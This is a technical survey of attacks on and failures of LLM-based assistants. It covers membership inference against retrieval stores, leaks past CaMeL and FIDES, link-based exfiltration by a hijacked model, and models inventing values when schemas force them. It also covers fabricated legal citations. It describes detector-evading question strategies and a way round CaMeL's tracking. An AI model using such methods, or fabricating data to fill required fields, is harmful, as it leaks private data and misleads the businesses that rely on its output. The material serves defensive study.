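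More recent work studies membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a document is in a retrieval store, the private collection that a system searches for material to put in the model's prompt. The attacker has a copy of the document but no access to the store, and can only question the assistant.

In Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the attacker has GPT-4o write 30 yes/no questions that are easy to answer with the document and hard without it. Each begins with a short description of the document's subject, so that the system will retrieve the document if it is there. For a paper on a proximity sensor for spherical robots, one question was whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the attacker's copy and supplies the correct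 answers. The attacker then scores the assistant's replies:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i = \text{don't know}]\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the assistant's reply to question $i$, $g_i$ is the correct answer, and each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score rises with every correct reply and falls by $\lambda$ with every "I don't know". A score above a threshold means the document is probably in the store.

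Naseh and colleagues tested this attack on three collections of scientific and medical texts with four models, using 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents from each collection. It correctly classified between 84% and 96% of the documents as stored or absent, and cost less than two cents per document. When only 1% of absent documents could be wrongly classified as stored, it found between 26% and 91% of the stored ones. A detector based on GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of the attack's questions, compared with nearly all of those from an older method that directly asked whether a passage was in the model's context.

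*DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses two questions to infer whether a retrieval system holds a particular document. The attacker asks whether a passage from the document is right, then asks again with about 6% of its words replaced. A "yes" followed by a "no" suggests that the system has the original text. Across five retrieval systems, the attack was right 69% of the time on medical conversations and 68% on COVID-19 research, where guessing would give 50%. Gao and colleagues also reached 74% on MaxKB and 62% on Dify, two commercial-grade platforms that they set up themselves.

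Two papers from May 2026 show how much more an attacker can learn when a wider range of answers is allowed. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues ask five open questions and check whether the document supports any statement in each reply. They measure success by AUC, the probability that a stored document scores higher than an absent one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In *E-MIA*, Guan, Zhuo and colleagues ask the assistant 28 true/false, single-choice, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions about the document.

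| Method | Questions per document | Form of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2 | yes/no | 68–69% correct on average |
| Naseh and colleagues | 30 | yes/no/don't know | 84–96% correct, AUC 0.93–0.995 |
| Naseh and colleagues' method, tested by Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | yes/no/don't know | AUC 0.63–0.93 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | free text | AUC 0.76–0.99 |
| Guan and colleagues | 28 | mixed | 97.7–99.9% correct |

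The set-ups differ, so only the two rows with five questions allow a close comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, attacks with five open questions found between 31% and 91% of the stored documents, while attacks with five yes/no questions found none in 11 of 12 set-ups. Much of this gap is probably due to chance: a system that guesses will get all five yes/no questions right one time in 32, or about 3% of the time, so even a perfect score can't meet a 1% limit. Asking more questions makes lucky guessing rarer, and Naseh and colleagues' original method asks 30. Restricting the assistant to yes or no therefore seems to raise the attacker's work from about five questions to about thirty, which is a small obstacle if a script asks them.

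In their exam, Guan and colleagues gave more weight to the question formats that best separated stored from absent documents: 31.2% for filling in blanks, 30.0% for multiple choice, 21.4% for single choice and 17.4% for true/false. The formats rank in the same order by capacity. Accuracy levelled off after 20 to 24 questions.

These experiments don't test a fixed schema directly. The attackers asked for short answers because they are easy to grade, but nothing forced the model to give them. The attackers could also ask any question, whereas the refund assistant has no field for arbitrary questions. An attacker would first have to hijack the model and give "refund" and "decline" new meanings. The models were also small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model might answer more questions about a public paper from memory, which would weaken the signal, but it could not do that for a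 private contract. The results are good evidence that a yes/no format alone does not protect a searchable private collection, but weaker evidence about an assistant with one narrow task.

### What "not found" gives away

Naseh and colleagues subtract points for "I don't know" because they noticed that systems often gave this answer when the document was missing. They consider it stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer. This complicates designing a program to fail closed, because a response saying that a record is missing also reveals to an attacker what the database lacks.

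A check against a public record, such as an index of scientific papers, does not have this problem, because anyone may search the index. The problem arises when the database is private and the user can see whether the lookup succeeded. Suppose the shop numbers its orders consecutively, and the assistant replies "no such order" to a number not yet issued and "that order is not on your account" to the number of someone else's order. A competitor could find the latest order number among a million possibilities in 20 requests, again by halving the range. Repeating this every month would reveal how many orders the shop receives. At a clinic, the reply "you may not view this patient's record" would confirm that the person is a patient.

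The refund program avoids this by searching for the order number and the account number together. The search returns no row whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to another customer, so the program can give the same reply in either case.

Security checks can leak in the same way. Garby and colleagues found an example in Google DeepMind's CaMeL. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome reveals one bit of it. Most such systems tolerate a leak of that size, but CaMeL's code runs inside an ordinary retry loop that its own tracking doesn't cover. An attacker who can run the loop repeatedly, with a different test each time, can collect the whole secret, which would take 54 runs for a sixteen-digit number.

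### Channels outside the schema

Counting the valid answers misses everything else an attacker can observe. Free-text fields are the most obvious gap because they can contain links. A hijacked model can write a link to the attacker's server with the secret in the address. If the program that displays the answer loads an image from that address, the server receives the secret without anyone clicking. A list of approved domains reduces this risk, although an approved domain can later change owners.

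Even an answer without free text can vary without changing its values, because JSON permits extra spaces and line breaks between its parts. If the engine allows them, the model can vary how many it writes. The program should therefore pass on the parsed values and discard the original text.

Failures also add outcomes. A Boolean field has two values, but the model may also refuse the request or reach its output limit before finishing. If the user can distinguish all four outcomes, the answer carries two bits, twice the one bit the schema allows. Two more outcomes add very little capacity to the schema with 110 answers.

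The number of calls and the time they take can carry information too. Suppose a program makes between one and four calls to the model before it replies, and the delay shows how many. An attacker who controls that number can combine each of the 110 answers with any of four delays, which makes 440 outcomes, or 8.8 bits. In practice, network delays would make the number of calls harder to infer.

FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, stops a program from sending secret data directly to someone not allowed to read it, but its guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from the order of the tool calls, their timing or the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues accept the leak through call order because preventing it would essentially forbid an agent to take any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

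CaMeL is designed to track such indirect leaks, but Garby and colleagues found a gap there too. In their example, a program sends an email only if a customer's balance is above some amount. CaMeL blocks the email if the program tests the balance directly. But an attacker can have the program test a variable that starts as "rich" and changes only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it, so if the balance is high, the variable stays public and the email goes out.

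### Which countermeasures help

A limit on the number of requests works best for large secrets. With the 110-answer schema, a limit of seven only just keeps an attacker from learning a full card number, because seven perfectly used answers would leave her with about 51 candidates, few enough to try one by one. A limit of three would leave about $7.5 \times 10^9$. She can get around a limit per account by opening more accounts, so the shop should also limit the number of customers whose requests can reach the same secret.

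Yes/no secrets are much harder to protect by limiting the number of questions, since an attack on one may need only two or five. An assistant that answers employees' questions all day can't cut each employee off after four, but a refund assistant can set a low limit because few customers need more than a couple of refunds in a week.

Coarser values give limited protection. If the developer replaces the scale from 0 to 10 with low, medium and high, the number of valid answers falls from 110 to 30, but the number of answers needed to extract a card number rises only from eight to eleven. To double the number of answers an attacker needs, the developer has to cut the number of valid answers to its square root, here from 110 to about 10. Removing free text and open-ended identifiers reduces what an attacker can extract much more.

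Uniform error messages barely inconvenience customers when they only hide the difference between a missing order and a stranger's order. They are more annoying if the shop also uses the same message for "not found" and "try again later", because a customer who mistyped her order number would then wait for no reason. Naseh and colleagues see no equally painless defence for retrieval systems. An operator could make the assistant answer questions about stored documents wrongly, which defeats its purpose, or make it answer equally well without the documents, which means it hardly needs them.

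Other defences disguise the signal, but how well they work depends on the attack. A protective instruction in the prompt reduced the AUC of Gao and colleagues' attack only from 0.75 to 0.71, but paraphrasing reduced it to 0.56. When Guan and colleagues rewrote both the questions and the replies, this barely affected their own exam, but the accuracy of Naseh and colleagues' method fell to 69%, although it had done well in its original tests against a system that rewrote questions. Nguyen and colleagues report that random noise in the output weakens yes/no attacks but not their open questions. Detectors also did poorly against those open questions. One based on GPT-4 caught about 6%, and another caught more but in some tests flagged up to 88% of harmless questions.

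Access rights on the data prevent such leaks, because a model can't leak a card number it never received. If a retrieval system searches only the documents that the current user may open, she can learn nothing from a membership test that she couldn't find out by opening them. Costa and colleagues extend the idea to data a model has combined. Each item can carry a list of permitted readers, and only people on both lists may read a result based on two items. If the customer and the staff may read the customer's message, and the courier and the staff may read the delivery note, only the staff may read an answer that draws on both. The shop would therefore have to make a deliberate exception to tell the customer its decision.

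Some decisions, however, depend on secret information. If the shop uses a confidential fraud score to decide which claims to pay, every decision reveals something about the score. Ordinary code can apply the score after the model has answered, so that a hijacked model never sees it. A persistent customer could still work out roughly where the threshold lies by seeing which of her claims succeed, but the shop can slow her down by limiting the number of claims she can make.

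## Whether a required format makes models invent answers

Suppose a customer writes that her order arrived broken and asks for a refund, but doesn't say which order she means. The refund schema requires six digits in `order_number` and has no value for a missing number. Even if the model answers "escalate", it still has to make up six digits. This happens without anyone attacking the assistant.

Some researchers have reported that required formats also make models worse at ordinary questions. Others blame those losses on badly matched prompts, and have proved that blocking invalid tokens cannot make a correct answer less likely. That proof doesn't cover the refund example, because the schema doesn't permit the correct answer.

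### Losses on reasoning tasks

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how five models of that time answered the same questions in prose and in formats such as JSON. Stricter formats generally led to worse reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 75% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 49% when it specified a schema. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%.

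Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a task of joining the last letters of several words, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the `answer` field before the `reason` field. Because a model generates text from left to right, it wrote the answer before doing any reasoning.

Formats did less harm in classification, where JSON mode often matched or beat prose. JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses, probably because the model could no longer give an answer that wasn't on the list. Tam and colleagues also tested OpenAI's schema enforcement with GPT-4o mini and found small differences in both directions. In maths, the model scored 91.7% with the schema and 94.6% in prose, but in joining letters it scored 86.1% with the schema and 83.1% in prose.

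Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which has a commercial interest in constrained decoding. According to *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), the reply showed that one Llama model's performance losses came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers. That article still holds that structured outputs can hurt performance.

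### Why a model needs room to reason

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computation per token. It solves longer problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) works out what a model loses if the required output grammar leaves no room for these intermediate results.

They proved that if the set of valid answers is finite, a model that must start its answer at once can solve only problems in the class $TC^0$, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input. Most theorists believe that this class excludes the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If they are right, no model of this type could get every network right under a grammar that permits only "0" or "1", because the model has a single step to decide.

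The remedy is to extend the grammar $G$ with a part $R$ for reasoning:

$$G_a \to R\,G$$

Banerjee and colleagues proved that for any computation a Turing machine can finish, there is a model with a fixed number of layers that can write out the steps and then give an answer in the required format. Their CRANE algorithm lets the model reason freely and enforces the format only between two markers, which the model writes when it is ready to answer. With CRANE, a small Qwen model solved 38% of a set of symbolic maths problems. The same model solved 29% when the format was enforced throughout. It also solved 29% when it reasoned freely and the format was never enforced, partly because 18% of the expressions it wrote were invalid.

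The refund schema permits about 150 billion answers, a finite number, so the limit applies to an assistant that starts its response with the opening brace. The limit hardly matters in practice for refunds, because matching a complaint to an order takes only a few steps. It matters more when a model has to work through a long policy with many exceptions.

### A proof that the mask does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, separate the effect of the mask from the effect of everything else that changes when a developer adopts a schema. Let $x$ be the prompt, $R$ the reasoning that the model has already written, and $Y^*$ the correct answer, made up of tokens $s_1^*$ to $s_T^*$. At step $t$ the mask permits certain tokens, whose original probabilities add up to $Z_t^*$. Renormalising divides the probability of each permitted token by $Z_t^*$. If the schema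 permits $Y^*$, multiplying over all the steps gives

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z^*}, \qquad Z^* = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t^*$$

Here $P$ is the probability without the mask and $P_C$ is the probability with it. Each $Z_t^*$ is at most 1, so $Z^*$ is too, and dividing by it can't lower the probability of the correct answer. Suppose "refund" is correct and has a probability of 0.60, "decline" has 0.20, and the other 0.20 belongs to words that cannot begin a valid answer. Then $Z^*$ is 0.80, and the mask raises "refund" to $0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75$ and "decline" to $0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25$.

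The proof holds only if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, so it doesn't contradict Banerjee and colleagues, whose restrictive grammar removes the reasoning.

The proof also counts only one string as correct. In an earlier example, "approve" and "refund" meant the same thing to the shop, and the mask lowered the probability of paying the customer from 90% to 75%. By the proof's measure, accuracy rose from 30% to 75%, because "approve" counted as wrong even before the mask was applied. This measure is fair if the shop's program cannot read "approve", but not if a person reads the answer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn developers to write schemas that allow every form they would accept as correct.

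In one of their smaller tests, they asked models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8% for the best of the four models, even though a suitable word was always available.

### Tests with matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues ran their main experiments on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared results with and without a mask that enforces the format and rules out invalid answers. When the prompt and expected format were the same in both cases, accuracy with the mask was always the same or higher. They conclude that most of the accuracy losses in earlier work came from comparing different prompts and formats.

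Some of the gains come from strict scoring. Without the mask, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K in JSON, because only 0.2% of its answers parsed. With the mask it scored 86.7%. The mask made the model's answers readable to the scoring program but didn't make the model better at maths.

Rules about the content of the answer gave more consistent gains. The largest, 17.4 percentage points, came when Llama 3 8B had to join the last letters of four names. Its accuracy was 53.6% when only JSON was enforced and 71.0% when a rule was added that the answer must have exactly four letters. In one case the model correctly identified the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the rule made it add the missing letter.

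The same rule would do harm in the refund assistant. If a customer leaves out a digit and writes "order 48291", the six-digit pattern makes the model add a sixth. With the four names, the model's reasoning contained the missing letter, but here nothing indicates which digit is missing.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments were also limited because they used simple JSON and tested rules about content mainly on the letter-joining task. They also forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered one model's score on competition maths by 6.6 percentage points.

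Their results also show that a developer can still lose accuracy through the choice of format. With the mask on, Llama 3 8B joined the letters correctly 2% of the time when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71% of the time when it reasoned in prose first. The mask was on in both cases, so it didn't cause the difference.

### How much the prompt and the schema contribute

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separately measured the effects of requesting and enforcing a format in six open models. Requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it during generation lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2% with almost no change in accuracy.

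Ray's test of three small models fits this pattern. About 12% of the answers were both valid and right when the prompt only asked for the format, and about 11% when the server enforced it. Enforcement mostly turned malformed answers into valid but wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy in three recent closed models when the prompt asked for a format, and none when the providers enforced JSON. In the open models, answering in prose and converting the answer to the required format in a second call improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Letting the model think before answering improved accuracy more on average but lowered it in 11 of the 72.

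Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss from a required format depends on how close a model is to its limits. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but JSON lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% with an equally detailed prompt that asked for prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the fall. Haiku recovered about 80% of the loss when it reasoned first and formatted afterwards.

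Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku on similar problems, but their JSON format was simpler than Fan's, which also required the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Haiku often reached its output limit before completing Fan's format, and Fan attributes much of Haiku's loss to that. But GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the usual limit, so truncation is not the whole explanation.

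Stronger models may lose a little accuracy on problems that are hard for them. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, but that is a difference of only seven answers out of 133. On a task as simple as reading a refund request, a good current model with a short schema probably won't lose enough accuracy for the shop to notice, if the request contains the answer.

### Questions with no answer

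*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tests models with a question they cannot answer from the information given. Usman wrote 40 social-media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. He then asked thirteen models how people were reacting. The counts don't show this, so any description of the crowd's mood was a fabrication.

Each model answered the same question about the same post in three formats. The first was prose. The second was a schema with an escape value, which lets the model mark a field as unknown (`insufficient_evidence` for enums and null for other fields). The third was a schema with no escape value that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication, with models ordered from least to most fabrication in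 prose.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape value | Schema without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
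| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most figures come from 40 trials. GPT-5.5 fabricated in one of 40 trials when answering in prose, never when the format included the escape value, and every time when it didn't. Ten of the thirteen models fabricated every time without the escape value. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, because it always refused the format and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials. These refusals prevent false data, but a program that expects JSON will treat them as errors.

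An instruction in the prompt did not reliably prevent fabrication. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when they had no data on reactions. The same instruction had reduced fabrication from 39% to 4% in prose answers, but with the required fields it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, although there were only ten trials per model.

### How strong the evidence against required fields is

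Usman concludes that the form causes the fabrication. His table supports this for fewer models than the count of ten out of thirteen suggests. Nine of the thirteen already fabricated at least 82% of the time in prose, so a required field could add at most 18 percentage points. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 E4B fabricated much more often with required fields than in prose, by 98 and 35 points respectively.

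The comparison also mixes two scoring methods, because ordinary code scored the JSON answers and a language model judged the prose. A second judge agreed with the model 93% of the time, which is enough to trust the jump from 2% to 100% but not a difference of a few points.

Usman ran the GPT and Claude models through their makers' command-line tools and put the schema in the prompt. No mask enforced it, so the models could refuse, as Haiku's answers show. GPT-5.5 therefore invented the values because the prompt asked for them, and the experiment can't show what it would do if the schema were enforced.

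Even so, GPT-5.5 invented answers under the required format, although it evidently could detect that the evidence was missing. The result was the same in a second test, with 20 support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented nothing in prose or when the schema allowed escape values, but it always invented something when the schema required an answer. When the tickets included the transcript, it filled in every field correctly.

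Whether the model invented an answer depended on the type of field. In 20 trials without a transcript, it made up the customer's sentiment, an enum, all 20 times, often inferring frustration from the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts. It invented entries for the list of complaints 3 times, and never invented the quotation, a string, because it could write that no quotation was available.

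Developers who removed free-text fields for security can still let the model indicate that it has no answer, without restoring those fields, by adding a value such as "unknown" to the enum.

### Why the proof and the experiment agree

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the schema permits the correct answer and note that constrained decoding can do harm when this assumption fails. In Usman's test, the correct answer is that there is no evidence, which the schema without an escape value does not permit.

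Suppose a model gives `insufficient_evidence` a probability of 0.97, "mixed" 0.02 and "positive" 0.01. If the enum contains all three, the model returns the correct answer, `insufficient_evidence`, 97% of the time. If the developer leaves that value out, the mask divides the other two probabilities by 0.03, which raises "mixed" to 0.67 and "positive" to 0.33. The model then fabricates an answer every time, and nothing in the output shows that "mixed" originally had a probability of only 0.02.

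The proof shows only that the mask won't make a permitted correct answer less likely than it was with the same prompt without the mask. It doesn't guarantee that a model will use an escape value. A model that gives the escape value almost no probability before masking will keep inventing answers.

When Usman enforced the schema during generation on five open models, all five fabricated in every one of their 40 trials, although escape values were available. None used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, the fields that determined whether an answer counted as a fabrication. Two models did use it, 12 times in total, for a field about how controversial the post was. Those two could therefore produce the value, but gave invented answers a higher probability in the other three fields. The five models had also fabricated at least 82% of the time in prose, so this test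 is better evidence about small models than about schemas.

### An escape value is not always enough

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested a similar option in tool selection. Three small Qwen models had to pick one of ten tools or answer "None", in English and in Korean. For 200 queries, none of the tools was suitable. Constrained decoding made the models worse at answering "None" than free generation did in four of the six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 percentage points, even though "None" was always an option.

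Part of that loss came from limiting the answer to one line, so Lee also measured the mask's effect separately. For the smallest model in English, the mask reduced correct uses of "None" from 59.0% to 35.5%. In Korean, it raised them from 44.0% to 63.5%, mainly by making unreadable answers readable.

The scoring probably explains why the English result seems to contradict the proof. Without the mask, a sentence that led up to "None" could count as correct. The mask forced the model to begin with "None" or the name of a tool, which ruled out some answers the scorer would have accepted. But when a suitable tool existed, the mask raised the same model's rate of correct choices from 16.5% to 43.0%.

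Schemas that require a minimum number of items cause a related problem. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight open models on 558 real documents, using schemas that required at least three or five items when the document contained fewer. One email contained a single request, but the schema required three. The model returned the request, another sentence from the email that wasn't a request, and "Thanks, Alan".

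When the prompt showed a minimum list length without enforcing it, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. When the server enforced the minimum, models padded 90.1% of the lists, and allowing "N/A" as an entry lowered this only to 51.0%. A maximum in the schema hardly affected padding. These results support Usman's warning about lists without relying on invented posts.

Most of the padding was real text from the document, so about half of it passed a check that each entry appears in the source. A database lookup can miss padding in the same way. If the shop's schema required at least two damaged items, the model might add an undamaged toaster from the same order, and the entry would pass the lookup because the customer had bought a toaster.

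Retries work well for broken JSON, but they can make invented answers more common. When Barali and Paudel sent back the error that a list was too short, the share of padded lists from Qwen3.5 9B rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. The model could correct the error only by inventing an item.

### Large schemas

Models can also fail to produce valid output when a schema has many fields. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 35 PDF documents and schemas with 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, the models produced valid output in 107 of 210 attempts. When the researchers switched on the providers' structured-output features, which are supposed to guarantee valid output, the number fell to 77. No model produced valid output for the 369-field schema in either mode.

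Nearly all of the fall came from one schema, for résumés, which every provider's structured-output feature rejected. Such a rejection is inconvenient but does not put false data into a system. Without the résumés, the models produced valid output in 81 of 168 attempts with the prompt and 77 of 168 with the feature.

Enforcement lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others. GPT-5 extracted 86.9% of the fields in credit agreements correctly with the prompt and 70.0% with enforcement. The difference is 22 fields across ten documents, so one or two bad extractions could account for most of it. On research papers, enforcement raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 6.2% to 51.0%. *ExtractBench* is therefore good evidence that providers' features can fail on large schemas, but it doesn't show that enforcement generally makes models invent more. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones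 may handle longer output.

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omissions from hallucinations, and developers can use the distinction in their own tests. An omission occurs when the model leaves out a value that the document contains, and a hallucination occurs when the model supplies a value that the document lacks. A single accuracy score would hide this difference, which matters because a refund program can recover from an omission by asking the customer but may act on a hallucination.

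### What this means for the refund schema

The original schema has an outlet for the decision, since the model can choose "escalate", but none for the order number or the amount. The shop can fix this by taking the amount from the database and listing the customer's own orders, as before, and adding an escape value to each remaining field. For a customer with two orders, the fields become:

```json
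{
  "order_number": {"type": "string", "enum": ["482913", "517060", "not_stated"]},
  "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["refund", "decline", "escalate", "unclear"]}
}
```

If the model returns "not_stated" or "unclear", the program should ask the customer a question rather than send the model an error message requiring a real number. The additional value in `decision` gives an attacker slightly more answers to choose from. For a customer with eight orders, it raises the number of valid answers from 27 to 36 and the capacity from 4.8 to 5.2 bits. This small increase is worth accepting to avoid forced guesses.

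The prompt should explain when each value applies and use the same labels as the enum, since models did worse when the labels differed. Any list in the schema may have a maximum length but should be allowed to be empty. The model should also be able to reason before it answers. The shop must keep that reasoning, which is free text, away from customers and from any model that can take actions.

None of this guarantees that the model will choose "not_stated" when it should. In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 nearly always used the escape values, but Sonnet 4.6 did so only 10% of the time. Yet Sonnet never invented anything about the untranscribed phone calls, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. The shop can test its own model by removing the order numbers and any other clues to the order from real messages, then counting how often the model still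 gives an order number. It would also need to run the unaltered messages, because a model that answers "not_stated" to everything would pass the first test.

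## What a match in the database proves

In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material by November 2026, based on a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Most concern people who represented themselves, but more than 800 concern licensed lawyers.

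A database lookup would have exposed the invented cases at once, just as it exposes an order number that doesn't exist. But a match only shows that the case or order exists. A real case may not support the point a lawyer cites it for, and a customer with a real order may falsely claim that the kettle arrived damaged.

### What a citation lookup tests

American lawyers cite a case by the volume, series and page where it begins. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series. CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a public page where anyone can look up one citation at a time. Developers can use an interface that compares every citation in a brief with the more than 18 million in the collection and flags any it can't find.

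The number in a citation can also lead to a different case from the one named. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a program has to compare the case names as well as look up the number.

Free Law Project sorts AI's legal mistakes into four kinds, and each has a counterpart in the shop.

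| Kind of error | In a court filing | In the refund assistant | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | a case that doesn't exist | an order that doesn't exist | a lookup |
| Misstated case | a real case that doesn't support the point | a real order, with nothing in the record about a crack | reading the source |
| Bad law | a real case that a later court overturned | an order the shop has already refunded, looked up in yesterday's copy | an up-to-date record |
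| Weak argument | a concession that hurts the client | "refund" when the customer wanted a new kettle | someone who knows what the client or customer wants |

A lookup catches only fake citations, not real decisions that are no longer good law. Lawyers check for those with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one.

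Fake citations have become rarer since ChatGPT's early days, though not steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake or misnamed, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o release in 2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The count excluded real cases cited for points they don't support, so the total of bad citations must have been higher.

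### Research tools built on real cases

Legal research tools search a database of real cases and put the results in the model's prompt. Vendors once presented this as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with just over 200 questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false, or if it was true but misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that didn't support it. The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The best, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

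LexisNexis could defend its slogan by saying that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also meet that standard.

Even a citator would not catch the error in one of their examples. Lexis+ AI stated that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that described the old standard and that no court had overturned. A lookup would have found *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis's own citator marked it as sound.

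These rates are too high to use as estimates for everyday research, because many of the questions were designed to cause errors. Seventy concerned conflicts between courts or changes in the law, and 22 contained a false premise. The rates are also old, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the test.

In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions collected in July 2025. Three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78–81% for accuracy on the questions they could answer, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Graders could give partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. Lawyers working without AI scored lower than every product, so avoiding the tools doesn't prevent errors. Access to a legal database made more difference to the scores for sources, where the legal tools averaged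 six points higher than ChatGPT.

The test can't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues examined have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing from it. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor did so after taking part, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors withdraw mainly when they do badly, the published scores make the products on the market look better than they are.

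In 2026, the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points unnecessarily. She doesn't say how often this happened. A database lookup would catch none of these errors.

### Programs that check court filings

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI agents can find bad citations that someone else has written. They took 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. The agents could search CourtListener and the web.

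| Agent | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% |

GPT-5 found 95.2% of quotations in which the researchers had swapped a word or two for synonyms, and 83.2% of statements that misrepresented a case. It found only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. More than a third of the missed errors that the researchers analysed went undetected because GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps before finishing. The agents also found over ten typing errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

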